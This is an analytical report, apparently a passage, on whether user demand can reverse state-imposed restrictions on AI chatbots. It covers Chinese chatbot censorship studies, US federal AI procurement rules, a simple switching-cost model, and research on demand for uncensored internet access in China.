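# Can user demand push AI providers away from values imposed by governments?

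## How a government's demands reach a model, and what users would have to do to reverse them

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, draft documents and converse in ordinary language. Most people use them through chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or the Chinese services DeepSeek and Doubao, and many now use a chatbot where they once used a search engine. The company that offers a model, called its provider, controls much of what users read in the model's answers. The provider can train the model to decline certain questions, leave out certain facts, or describe a disputed event in a particular way.

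Governments have begun to press AI providers on the values their models express. China requires chatbots to uphold official values, and the United States sets conditions about ideology for the models its agencies buy. But providers also depend on their users, who can stop paying or switch to another provider, and it is not obvious whether providers depend more on governments or on users.

A state-imposed value restriction is a limit on what a model says or does that the provider adopts because a government requires or presses for it. If a company keeps its chatbot away from party politics because its managers dislike controversy, the restriction is not state-imposed, even if the refusal looks the same to users. The term does not imply that the government is wrong. Market discipline is the pressure on a provider to change its product because users leave, pay less or pay a rival. Where it works,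 one would expect some value pluralism, meaning that users can choose among models that express different political and moral values.

How much users can push back depends on which providers the government can reach. If a rule binds every provider in a country, a dissatisfied user will find some version of the same restriction at every lawful competitor. If providers compete for the same users but answer to different governments, one government's restriction is a defect in one of several products that a user elsewhere can choose from. A government may also leave the general market alone and attach conditions to its own purchases, which can be large enough that companies adapt.

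### One rule for every provider: China

Since 15 August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public in China have had to follow a set of government rules called the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Pan and Xu (2026) set out the main provisions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Providers must use lawful training data and prevent illegal content by screening and by retraining their models. Under Article 17, a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator,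 before it opens to the public. Article 21 leaves penalties to existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law.

China censors AI models the way it already censored social media. The state sets the standard, the companies do the censoring, and the CAC watches the companies and can fine them or shut them down. The CAC counted 238 services that completed the filing in 2024, and it keeps supervising companies after they file. From April to July 2025 it ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. It then reported that the developer BaiChuan had tightened its rules for collecting web data, and that 360 and DeepInsight had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material. Before the rules arrived, China had already begun to block ChatGPT, the most obvious foreign alternative, in February 2023.

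Pan and Xu tested whether models behave differently under government rules, which the rules alone cannot prove. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked before blocking the whole Chinese edition in 2015. They put the questions to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025) and five American ones (Meta's Llama2, an "uncensored" variant of it, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, though they could not complete all 100 with Ernie Bot at every setting.

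The main measure is the refusal rate, the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. With questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models' rates ranged from zero for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to 2.8% for the uncensored Llama2. All nine models are now old, and the exact figures will have changed, but a gap that large is hard to explain as noise.

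Users can also see only the refusals, not the other ways a model's answers differ. Even after Pan and Xu set refusals aside, the Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, and some of their answers were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. The two groups overlap on accuracy, though. BaiChuan and ChatGLM gave completely inaccurate answers about 8% of the time, within the non-Chinese models' range of 6 to 10%, while DeepSeek did so about 22% of the time.

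These figures could have little to do with the government. Companies build for their customers, and perhaps Chinese customers want a cautious chatbot. If they do, market competition will preserve the restrictions. Pan and Xu make three comparisons to test this and two other rival explanations, differences in training text and differences in technical resources.

The comparison most relevant to user demand uses the 30 of 145 questions that Pan and Xu classed as less sensitive. These questions leave out dissidents and repression, and the researchers checked that information about each topic was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. The Chinese models refused these questions far less often, and most of the gap between them and the American models disappeared. If cautious customers or small budgets explained the refusals, the gap should have remained. This is good evidence against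 a general preference for caution, but weaker evidence against a narrower one. Customers who are happy to read about regulations but would rather not have a chatbot bring up Liu Xiaobo would produce the same pattern. But this explanation assumes that customers' reluctance begins at about the same level of sensitivity as the censor's.

Pan and Xu also compared languages. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if they had learned from text written under censorship. But the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. This comparison is meant to test the effect of training data, but it also has some bearing on demand. People who write in English are less likely to be the mainland customers whose preferences the sceptic has in mind, yet the models did not refuse them much less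 often.

Finally, the version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused far less than later Chinese models. This is some evidence that the Measures increased refusals, but it comes from one model, and Pan and Xu point out that the model's academic origins may explain its openness just as well.

The study is observational, with measurements at two points in time, and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. Rival explanations may each account for part of the gap, but the comparisons show that none can account for all of it. That is enough for this report to treat Chinese models' refusals on political questions as largely state-imposed, though some might persist even if the government lost interest.

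### Weights and serving layer

What a user has to leave to escape a restriction depends on where the restriction sits in the system. Some restrictions are in the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. A tendency to refuse that is in the weights is copied along with them. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Other restrictions are in the serving layer, the filters and other software that the provider runs around the model in its own app or website. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model on another machine avoids these restrictions.

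Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues measured the serving layer directly in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). In March 2025 they asked five Chinese chat services 80 sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and repeated every question five times. Software typed the questions into the web page as a person would, while the researchers recorded the traffic between the browser and the company's servers so they could compare what the server sent with what the user finally saw.

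The study found filters at three points. A service may reject the question before the model processes it. It may stop after searching the web but before sending any answer. Or it may check the answer as the model writes it and cut it off. Qwen, for instance, correctly answered "Who is the leader of China?" with "Xi Jinping", then replaced the answer with a content security warning. Filters on the question were very consistent, and in four of the services they blocked the same questions in all five attempts. Filters on the answer were erratic. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, only 29 were blocked in all five attempts.

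| Service (company) | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 4% | 6% | 8% |

*Share of the 80 questions that each service blocked in at least one of five attempts, March 2025. Source: Ablove and colleagues.*

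The five companies in the table differ surprisingly in how much they filter, given that all of them work under the same Measures. The rule evidently leaves providers some discretion, and a user in China who dislikes filters could in principle move from Baidu-Chat to Doubao without breaking any law. This doesn't show that Doubao is candid, because the table counts only filters outside the model, and a service has less need to filter a subject that its model has learned to avoid.

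Ablove and colleagues also observed such learned behaviour, though it was not their main subject and they call the observations anecdotal. The DeepSeek model itself sometimes generated refusals when asked about the Great Leap Forward. When asked five times why the foreign minister Qin Gang lost his post, Qwen once described a normal rotation of officials and four times gave the official announcement and the reports of an extramarital affair. Refusals of this kind appeared on average in only three of five attempts. According to the researchers, the filters exist because training alone does not suppress a topic reliably enough for a company whose regulator expects strict compliance.

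The two kinds of restriction also differ in how easily users notice them. Most people will suspect something when a warning replaces a half-written answer. Restrictions are harder to recognise in Baidu-Chat, which may show only a word or two of a longer answer, and in Doubao, which words its refusal like an ordinary reply. A false or slanted answer from the model itself gives no sign of restriction. Pan and Xu similarly argue that chatbots in general make suppression less obvious than a blocked web page does, because they nearly always produce some reply, even if it is an apology or an excuse. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly for a reason few tourists would guess, which is that nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

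So neither study measures everything a user encounters. Pan and Xu questioned the models through programming interfaces, and they note that consumer apps can behave differently, for example by deleting a whole conversation. Their refusal rates therefore can't be compared with the block rates in the table, even where the numbers for DeepSeek are close.

### Competition between providers under different governments

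A filter in the serving layer is technically easy to vary by country. A company could keep it for users in China and switch it off for everyone else, as one might expect if it wanted foreign customers who can also choose an American product. In February 2025, Ablove and colleagues tried the five services from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. They found no difference between locations in how the blocking worked or which questions each service rejected. In their conference slides, they describe this as Chinese censorship exported abroad, since they met the same filters when they used the services from the United States.

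Foreign competition may also have had a different effect. The same slides say that pressure from global competition explains why the system leaks, letting nearly complete answers reach the user's browser before the filter acts. The reasoning appears to be that users expect an answer to start at once, and checking the whole text first would make the service feel slow. If so, the companies gave users the speed they wanted but kept the restriction. This explanation is an interpretation, and the researchers had no access to the companies' deliberations.

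Users outside China also have a reason to put up with the filters, because Chinese models are cheap. Ablove and colleagues report that in early 2025 a million tokens (fragments of words) of output from DeepSeek's R1 cost $2.19, against $60 for OpenAI's comparable o1. Those prices are long out of date, but low prices still help explain why businesses abroad adopt Chinese models. A business that never asks about Tiananmen loses nothing by the restriction, and at those prices it would have paid about 27 times as much for o1's output to avoid it.

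### The government as customer: the American procurement order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It applies only to models that federal agencies buy or build, and in it he accepts that Washington should be slow to regulate how models behave on the private market. Agencies may procure only models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that it not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that developers not deliberately build partisan judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

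One can dispute whether this is a restriction or the removal of one. The administration argues that some models had already acquired a slant. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and DEI is the only dogma it names. Under the definition given above, the answer does not matter, because a provider that alters its model to keep a federal contract does so under government pressure.

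The legal demand is milder than the title suggests. Vendors may satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), the specifications or the results of evaluations. The sanction is contractual. If an agency terminates a contract for noncompliance, after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, the vendor pays to decommission the system.

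On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the White House, followed with detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It requires agencies to write the principles into new contracts for language models, amend existing contracts where practical, and update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026. At a minimum, vendors must supply their acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, materials for users, and a way for users to report offending outputs. Agencies may also ask about training, filters, tests for political bias, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. A federal buyer can therefore learn of a foreign restriction that an ordinary subscriber would discover only by accident. The guidance exempts national security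 systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them, and it lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

One contract clause shows how firm such demands are once suppliers object. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the federal government, published a first draft in March 2026, shortly after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects the two events. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares that draft with the June revision. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems complied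 with the Unbiased AI Principles, and the June draft removed that qualifier, so that they had to ensure compliance outright.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections to the draft. The "unbiased AI principles" drew some of the objections. The final text is much softer. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), it drops most references to the principles, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments, and contractors now need only make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually. GSA also capped the contractor's liability for decommissioning at 25% of the affected order. GSA kept the right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend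 a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that a formal rulemaking will still follow.

The pressure changed at least the wording of only one agency's clause, and it came from companies that sell to the government, not from people who use chatbots. A day after that clause took effect, the Pentagon's head of acquisition policy sent out contract templates for applying the principles to military purchases, with a reminder that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

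None of these texts requires a company to change what it sells to the public. A provider can offer agencies a separate configuration with its own standing instructions. The restriction affects ordinary users only if the provider finds it cheaper or safer to maintain one model for everyone.

### What demand has to accomplish

Users can reverse a restriction in any of these settings only if several things happen in sequence.

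1. Users notice that the model has withheld or slanted something.
2. They care about it enough to give something up.
3. An alternative without the restriction exists and is open to them.
4. They actually switch to it, or stop paying.
5. Their leaving costs the provider more than disobeying the government would.

The middle three steps come down to a comparison that each user makes. A user who has noticed the restriction, and has somewhere to go, leaves when

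V > Δp + S + Q

Here V is the most the user would pay each month for uncensored answers. Δp is the rival's monthly price minus the present one. S is the switching cost, which covers the money, time, lost history and risk involved in changing provider, spread over the months the user expects to stay. Q is the value of whatever the rival does worse. Both Δp and Q can be negative, in which case the user might have left even without the restriction.

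The inequality assumes the user knows both that an answer was restricted and that an unrestricted one exists elsewhere. A user who doesn't know this behaves as though V were zero, however much they would mind if told. S includes friction, meaning small obstacles such as delay or inconvenience. Where V is small for most people, a little friction will keep most of them from switching.

The provider makes a different comparison. It drops the restriction when

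N × a × l × m > p × F

On the left, N is the number of users, a is the share who notice the restriction, l is the share of those noticing users who leave because of it, and m is the yearly margin the provider earns on each user. On the right, p is the probability that the government punishes disobedience within the year, and F is what the punishment would cost. The first inequality helps determine l, since the users who leave are those who notice, have an alternative, and for whom V exceeds the costs of moving.

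Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user would pay $3 a month for uncensored answers. A rival that offers them costs $2 a month more than the user's present service. The user values the trouble of switching at $24, or $2 a month over a year, and the rival's slightly worse performance on daily tasks at $1 a month. These disadvantages total $5 a month, more than the $3 benefit, so the user stays. If the rival matched the present service on price and quality, only the $2 for the trouble of switching would remain, and the user would switch.

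Now suppose the provider has 10 million users and earns $20 a year on each, or $200 million in all. One user in twenty notices the restriction, and one in ten of those leaves, so the provider loses 50,000 users and $1 million in margin. Removing the restriction would carry a 30% chance of a $50 million penalty, an expected cost of $15 million, so the provider keeps it. Keeping it would cost more than removing it only if the share of all users who notice and leave (a × l) rose from 0.5% to more than 7.5%. If one in ten of those who notice still left, more than three quarters of all users would have to notice.

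When the government can close the service, the result is harsher. The penalty is then at least the whole year's margin, N × m, which appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is

a × l > p

The share of users who notice and leave must exceed the probability of closure. In the example, that means more than 30% of all users. If only one in ten of those who notice would leave, the share could not exceed 10%, even if everybody noticed. Being larger does not help a provider, because it has proportionately more to lose. The threat is real in China, where the authorities ordered two sites to stop operating in July 2023 for offering generative AI without meeting the legal requirements, according to reports cited by Ablove and colleagues.

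The formula leaves out the new users a provider might gain by dropping a restriction, and the users it might lose because they preferred the model as it was. It also leaves out partial compliance, though the range from Doubao to Baidu-Chat indicates that providers have options between full obedience and open defiance.

The terms still take different values in the three settings. Under a rule that binds every provider, l is small because users lack lawful alternatives, and F can be the entire business. For a Chinese company's users abroad, l could be much larger, and p is close to zero if the authorities in Beijing do not mind what foreigners read. Even a few departures should then be enough to make the company switch off the filter outside China. The uniform blocking of early 2025 suggests that departures were negligible, that companies did not believe p was so low, or that nobody had yet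 thought a second configuration worth the effort. For an American vendor, F is the margin on its federal business plus a decommissioning bill, which under the GSA clause cannot exceed a quarter of the order. A company with many subscribers and few federal contracts could afford to refuse such a buyer, unlike one that depends on government work.

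## Who pays for the uncensored internet in China: a field experiment and a sudden block

People in China could pay to get around state censorship long before they had chatbots. The government blocks many foreign websites with a filtering system known as the Great Firewall, and a virtual private network (VPN) bypasses it by routing the user's traffic through a computer abroad. At the end of 2015, some VPNs and similar tools were free, and others cost up to $25 a month. They gave access to Google, YouTube, Facebook and nine of the world's twenty most visited news websites, all of which the firewall blocked. Yet only about 3% of China's internet users regularly bought one, according to an estimate in Chen and Yang's *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018).

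There are two possible explanations for that figure. People may want what the firewall blocks but be put off by the cost and trouble of getting it, or they may want it so little that they would ignore it even if it were free. A cheap and convenient rival could draw many users away from a censored product in the first case, but few in the second. Researchers have studied this question with websites, not AI models, so applying their results to chatbots is an inference. But they were able to observe what people did and paid, in one case for a year and a half.

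### A tax on information

The political scientist Margaret Roberts attributes the low use of VPNs to friction, one of three ways she says the Chinese government censors. In 2017 she told the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, that the government threatens punishment (fear), makes information harder to reach or spread (friction), and distracts people or dilutes the information with other material (flooding). This classification goes back to her 2014 doctoral dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*.

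Roberts compares friction, which includes a VPN's monthly fee, to a tax, because people who badly want the information can still get it, while most others give up. She explained in Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* that a country with foreign trade, travel and academic exchange can hardly keep out all outside information, and that trying to do so has an economic cost. Friction also attracts less attention than a ban because, as she told Farrell in the interview *China is weaponizing online distraction*, it steers people elsewhere without making the censorship obvious.

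Roberts's later book analyses a 2015 survey of Chinese city dwellers, of whom 5% had ever got past the firewall. Only 30% knew that it existed, according to China Books Review's *Behind the Great Firewall*. That is a share of all respondents, including those who had never been online. *Северная Корея и Китай в действии, в РФ*, a thread on a forum about internet blocking, says that 60% of respondents had used the internet, and 52% of those knew about the firewall and the ways around it. Many people stayed behind the firewall because they didn't know about it, but even among those who knew, only about one in six had ever got past it.

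A tax this light should deter only people who place little value on what they are missing or misjudge its value. An experiment can test this by removing the tax for some people and observing what they do.

### Free access for eighteen months

The economists Chen and Yang ran this experiment in Beijing. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities, 1,490 of them from a top-ranked institution reputed to be the most liberal in China. The invitation described a study of students' beliefs in an age of globalisation and did not mention internet access, so students cannot have signed up because of an interest in censorship. Chen and Yang left the 331 students who already used a circumvention tool out of the random assignment but followed them for comparison.

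They divided the other 1,476 into four groups. In one, 313 students received free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Another 650 received the same access plus four months of encouragement to read foreign news. A third group of 328 received the encouragement without the access, to check whether the researchers' endorsement alone would change opinions. The remaining 185 received neither.

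The experiment provided free access through one of the best tools on the Chinese market, which normally cost $25 a month. The tool took less than a minute to set up and then ran automatically on computers and phones. In the user's inequality, the experiment cut the extra price to zero and the switching cost to almost nothing.

The encouragement had two phases of two months each. First, the students received four newsletters, which introduced blocked websites such as the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* and pointed out that foreign outlets often report sensitive events differently. Then they received four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer. They could find the answer only on the front page of the *Times*'s Chinese edition, where it took no more than a couple of minutes.

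Chen and Yang measured demand in several ways. The tool's server logged about 1.5 billion records of visits to foreign websites, with the students' knowledge and under participant numbers instead of names. To measure willingness to pay, the researchers used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. In its usual form, each person names the most they would pay, the experimenter draws a price at random, and anyone who named at least that much buys at the drawn price. Since buyers do not pay the amount they named, they gain nothing by understating it. When the free subscriptions ran out in April 2017, the researchers offered students the chance to renew with their own money, at $4.50 a month for at least three months.

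| | Access only | Access and encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Activated the tool | 55% | 68% |
| Used it actively | 40% | 46% |
| All foreign websites, minutes a week | 220 | 223 |
| *New York Times*, minutes a week | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Wikipedia, minutes a week | 0.4 | 3.8 |

*Active use means use on more than 40 days after the encouragement ended. Browsing times are averages for the same period, converted from minutes a day, and count students who never activated the tool as zero. Source: Chen and Yang.*

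Almost half of the students given only access never activated it, despite repeated reminders. Chen and Yang also gave some students a free account with Youku, a Chinese video service, and announced it through the same channels. 86% of the winners activated it within a week, which suggests that the students who never activated their access had not simply overlooked the message.

Students in the access-only group who actively used the tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, especially Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. But fewer than 5% of them visited foreign news sites more than twice a week. They could have read political news on Twitter or through Google, where encryption hid what they read. Chen and Yang found that the students' total browsing time did not rise when sensitive news broke. This is only weak evidence that they weren't reading political news there, because a student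 could switch from music videos to politics without spending more time online.

The newsletters had no visible effect on what the encouraged students read, but the paid quizzes raised their reading of the *Times* to 5.6 minutes a week. Most of the increase lasted for the remaining year of the experiment, when nobody was paying them. Even the *Times*'s paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes a week on its website. The students also read more when there was more to learn. Their reading was 157% above its average in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about the offshore wealth of politicians and their families, and 180% above it in the week when Donald Trump spoke by phone with Taiwan's president. The encouragement changed what students did on foreign websites but hardly changed the total time they spent there.

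It also raised students' willingness to pay for uncensored access by $1.05 a month, or 34%, from an implied starting point of about $3. When the free period ended, about 23% of the students who had received both access and encouragement renewed. They paid $21.50 up front on average, enough for nearly five months at the offered price. Fewer than 1% of the control group bought the same tool on the same terms. Including those who said they would buy another tool, 52% of the encouraged group were likely to keep their access.

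The 23% of encouraged students who paid were buying access to the whole foreign internet, not just its news, for less than a fifth of the tool's normal price. Chen and Yang had set this discounted price at the treated students' median willingness to pay a year earlier. Among students who had received access without encouragement, nearly 21% intended to renew, though almost none of them read foreign news. (Actual renewals in this group were significantly below 23%.) Some of the encouraged students would therefore presumably have paid for Google and YouTube alone, so the share who paid for the sake of political news must be smaller than 23%.

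### Why the students had not wanted it

Chen and Yang attribute the low demand mainly to students underestimating the value of uncensored news. Fewer than 1% of the students said in the first survey that they were unaware of the censorship, but students disagreed about how much it hid. One question asked how much more they would learn about a story from foreign outlets after reading a domestic report, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 10 (almost everything). Students who already owned a circumvention tool gave higher answers than those who did not. The encouraged students raised their answers during the experiment, while the control group continued to see little value in foreign outlets.

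The underlying model is a one-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A person chooses repeatedly between a familiar option and an unfamiliar one, whose value they can learn only by trying it. Someone who starts with a low enough opinion of the unfamiliar option never tries it, and so never finds out that the opinion was wrong. Ten dollars' worth of quizzes got the students to try the unfamiliar option. V in the user's inequality is therefore the value that users expect, which can stay far below the value they would discover.

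Fear of the authorities, the obvious rival explanation, fits the results badly. A $2.50 reward would hardly overcome serious fear. About 77% of the men and 62% of the women in the study used the logged connection to look at pornography at least once, so monitoring did not make them especially cautious. Students who noticed in April 2016 that China had blocked *The Economist* read it more. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and Yang add that no one had faced charges merely for browsing blocked websites, although people who spread blocked material to large audiences had. Those charges may help explain why the students passed on so little of what they learned. A student who knew about a sensitive event made a roommate only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

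A lack of interest in politics does not fit well either, because the students' reading closely followed the news. Underestimation remains a possible explanation, but reading the *Times* may also have become a habit, or the students may have put off a small chore until someone paid them to do it. Chen and Yang acknowledge that their experiment cannot rule these out, though they note that habit alone would not explain why the students also changed their minds about the value of foreign news. The researchers' apparent approval of foreign media is a less likely cause, because the students who received the encouragement without access did not change their views in the same way.

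For a company that wants to sell uncensored information, the failure of the newsletters matters more than the difference between habit and belief. Telling students that better sources existed did not change their behaviour, but getting them to use one did. The newsletters always came before the quizzes, so they may have made the quizzes more effective. Even so, this evidence suggests that a company that only advertised uncensored information would have attracted hardly anyone.

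The sample is the most serious limit on these results. At the elite university 22% of participants already had a circumvention tool, compared with 3.4% at the lower-ranked one. The experiment excluded these students, who most wanted access, and measured demand among the rest. Those who remained were unusually educated and at ease with technology, which may have made them more responsive than other Chinese citizens. On the other hand, many came from privileged families, were already well informed and had little spare time. The experiment changed the views of students from poorer households more, so exposure could have a larger effect on the wider population. The 23% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of Chinese adults who would pay. The sample casts less doubt on the finding that students read almost no foreign news unprompted, because students at a liberal university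 would be expected to be among its keenest readers.

Chen and Yang also simulated what would happen if every student at the university had access. Free access alone would raise the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers by about three percentage points. Adding the encouragement would raise it by another 30 points, to 98%. The simulation assumes the government would not respond, but it probably would if an entire university started reading the foreign press.

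### The blocking of Instagram

The students in Beijing had to learn the value of an uncensored internet they had never used, whereas millions of people were already using Instagram, the photo-sharing service, every day when the Chinese government's firewall suddenly blocked it on 29 September 2014. Mass protests had begun in Hong Kong three days earlier, and the government apparently wanted to keep pictures of them from reaching the mainland.

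In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied the consequences of China's block of Instagram. They collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with locations in mainland China. After the block, anyone posting from there needed a VPN or similar tool. The number of people in the sample who posted each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, about 53% of the earlier level. Some of them must have had a VPN already, and people who tag their location are not typical users. But downloads show that many others were new to VPNs. The app VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that very roughly 8 to 16 million people crossed the firewall to stay on Instagram.

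The users who stayed had received more likes and comments before the block than those who gave up, so they had more to lose and knew exactly what it was. They also had help. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* described a forum where, at one point on the day of the block, people were posting several new VPN tutorials every minute. When many people lose access to the same service at once, each of them can find a way around the block more easily.

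A VPN that gives access to Instagram also gives access to everything else behind the firewall. New Twitter accounts in the mainland rose by more than 600% on the day of the block, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. Almost 80% of the first accounts these new users followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, and only 1% of their first ten posts mentioned politics in Hong Kong, which suggests they were not dissidents. By their second day, however, they were discussing Hong Kong politics about as much as established users did. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the firewall had blocked also jumped, including pages about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. Wikipedia's figures do not show where readers are, but the sudden interest in decades-old events suggests that people were seeing the pages for the first time.

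Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, and distinguish it from the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes people curious about it. Instagram lost users, but others went around the firewall to keep up their habit of using it, which also gave them access to censored political content. The protests probably don't explain the rush to Twitter, because they had been going on for two days without causing one, and Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, where they took place.

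Some of the political interest lasted. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, Hobbs and Roberts checked when the Chinese-language Twitter users who discussed his death had joined. About three times as many had joined in the week after the Instagram block as normal sign-up rates would predict. But total sign-ups that week were about six times the normal rate, so the average newcomer was roughly half as likely to join the discussion as someone who had signed up in an ordinary week.

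Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects only where people lose access suddenly, lack good substitutes and face little risk of punishment. A government can avoid the first condition by restricting access gradually. By their account, the Chinese authorities slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which gave users time to switch to domestic services.

### The first months of COVID-19

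A crisis can also push people to get around the firewall, even when the government hasn't blocked anything new. When China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, people urgently wanted to know about the new virus, and official news had been slow to report it. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) tracked the use of Twitter and Wikipedia through the following months.

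The number of people posting on Twitter in Chinese from the mainland rose at once to 1.4 times its earlier level, and after the lockdown it settled about 10% above that earlier level. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, use doubled and was still at that level 30 days later. The researchers compared accounts' new followers from the mainland with those from Hong Kong, where the firewall does not apply. Foreign news agencies, independent Chinese journalists and activists gained disproportionately many followers from the mainland. Chinese state media had only a small relative gain, and entertainers had a slight relative loss. A year later, 88% to 90% of the new mainland followers of the politically sensitive accounts were still following them.

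Readers' interest went beyond the epidemic. Relative to the rest of Chinese Wikipedia, views of pages about China's past leaders rose by 42% during the lockdown, and views of pages that the firewall had once blocked individually rose by 15%. Chang and colleagues found no comparable increases in Persian, Russian, German or Italian, the languages of four other countries with early outbreaks, where readers could open Wikipedia freely. Views of pages about past leaders also rose in German and Italian, but in short bursts that did not match the lockdowns.

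So people will seek out a product they have never used if they suddenly need it. But the researchers estimate that the crisis brought Twitter only about 320,000 new users, fewer than one in two thousand of China's internet users. The people who went looking were not necessarily turning against the government. Surveys over the same months showed support for the Communist Party rising, although people in China do not always tell pollsters what they think.

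### Losing a product and never having had one

People in China who have used only domestic chatbots are in much the same position as the Beijing students before the experiment. China blocked ChatGPT before most people there could have come to depend on it, so they have little basis for judging what an unrestricted model would add. Their unprompted demand would be even weaker than the students' because they often cannot tell that a chatbot's answers are censored, whereas the students knew their news was.

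Other differences favour demand for uncensored chatbots. The students had to visit a newspaper regularly and look through it to find censored news. A person with an unrestricted chatbot only has to ask, and may come across a censored fact while asking about something else. The gateway effect could also apply. People in China who buy access to American chatbots for programming or translation also get uncensored political answers, whether or not they would have paid for those separately.

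The closest equivalent to the Instagram block would be the sudden loss of a whole chatbot that people used every day. Like Instagram's users, they would know its value from experience, and many would probably go to some trouble to keep it. They would have less reason to insist on that particular chatbot, because their circle of friends isn't tied to it and China has plenty of domestic substitutes. A filter on political questions takes away much less. It disrupts only the habits of people who regularly ask such questions, and a company can extend it topic by topic. Most restrictions on Chinese chatbots were there from a user's first day, so they didn't take away anything users were used to having.

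Paying for an uncensored product may also put no pressure on the censored one. The encouraged students in Beijing added a foreign news source, but domestic outlets remained their main one, and they knew as much as other students about events that those outlets covered. Chatbot users can likewise keep a free domestic service for everyday work and use a foreign one for the occasional sensitive question. The domestic company then loses almost no revenue, however many of its users pay for the alternative.

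The government had even less reason to give way. It kept Instagram blocked, and the block became harder to evade. VPN companies reported growing disruption from November 2014, culminating in a firewall upgrade in January 2015. Hobbs and Roberts cannot establish that the surge of new VPN users was the cause.

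## State-controlled news in Russia: why readers stay with outlets whose slant they dislike

In 2014, Russians who distrusted the government's version of the news could easily read another without a VPN. Independent news sites were legal, and almost all of them were free. Even so, four of the five most popular online outlets either belonged to the government or were exposed to its influence. Government-controlled and independent coverage could differ sharply. After street violence and a fire killed 48 people in the Ukrainian city of Odessa on 2 May that year, independent Russian outlets reported that both sides had thrown petrol bombs, while one government-controlled site ran the headline "116 people burned alive by fascists in Odessa".

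In terms of the user's inequality, the extra price of switching was zero and the switching cost was close to zero. Readers who stayed either liked the slant or valued something else about these outlets enough to put up with it. The economists Simonov and Rao (2021) tried to separate these two explanations in *Demand for Online News under Government Control*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2022.

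### Separating slant from everything else

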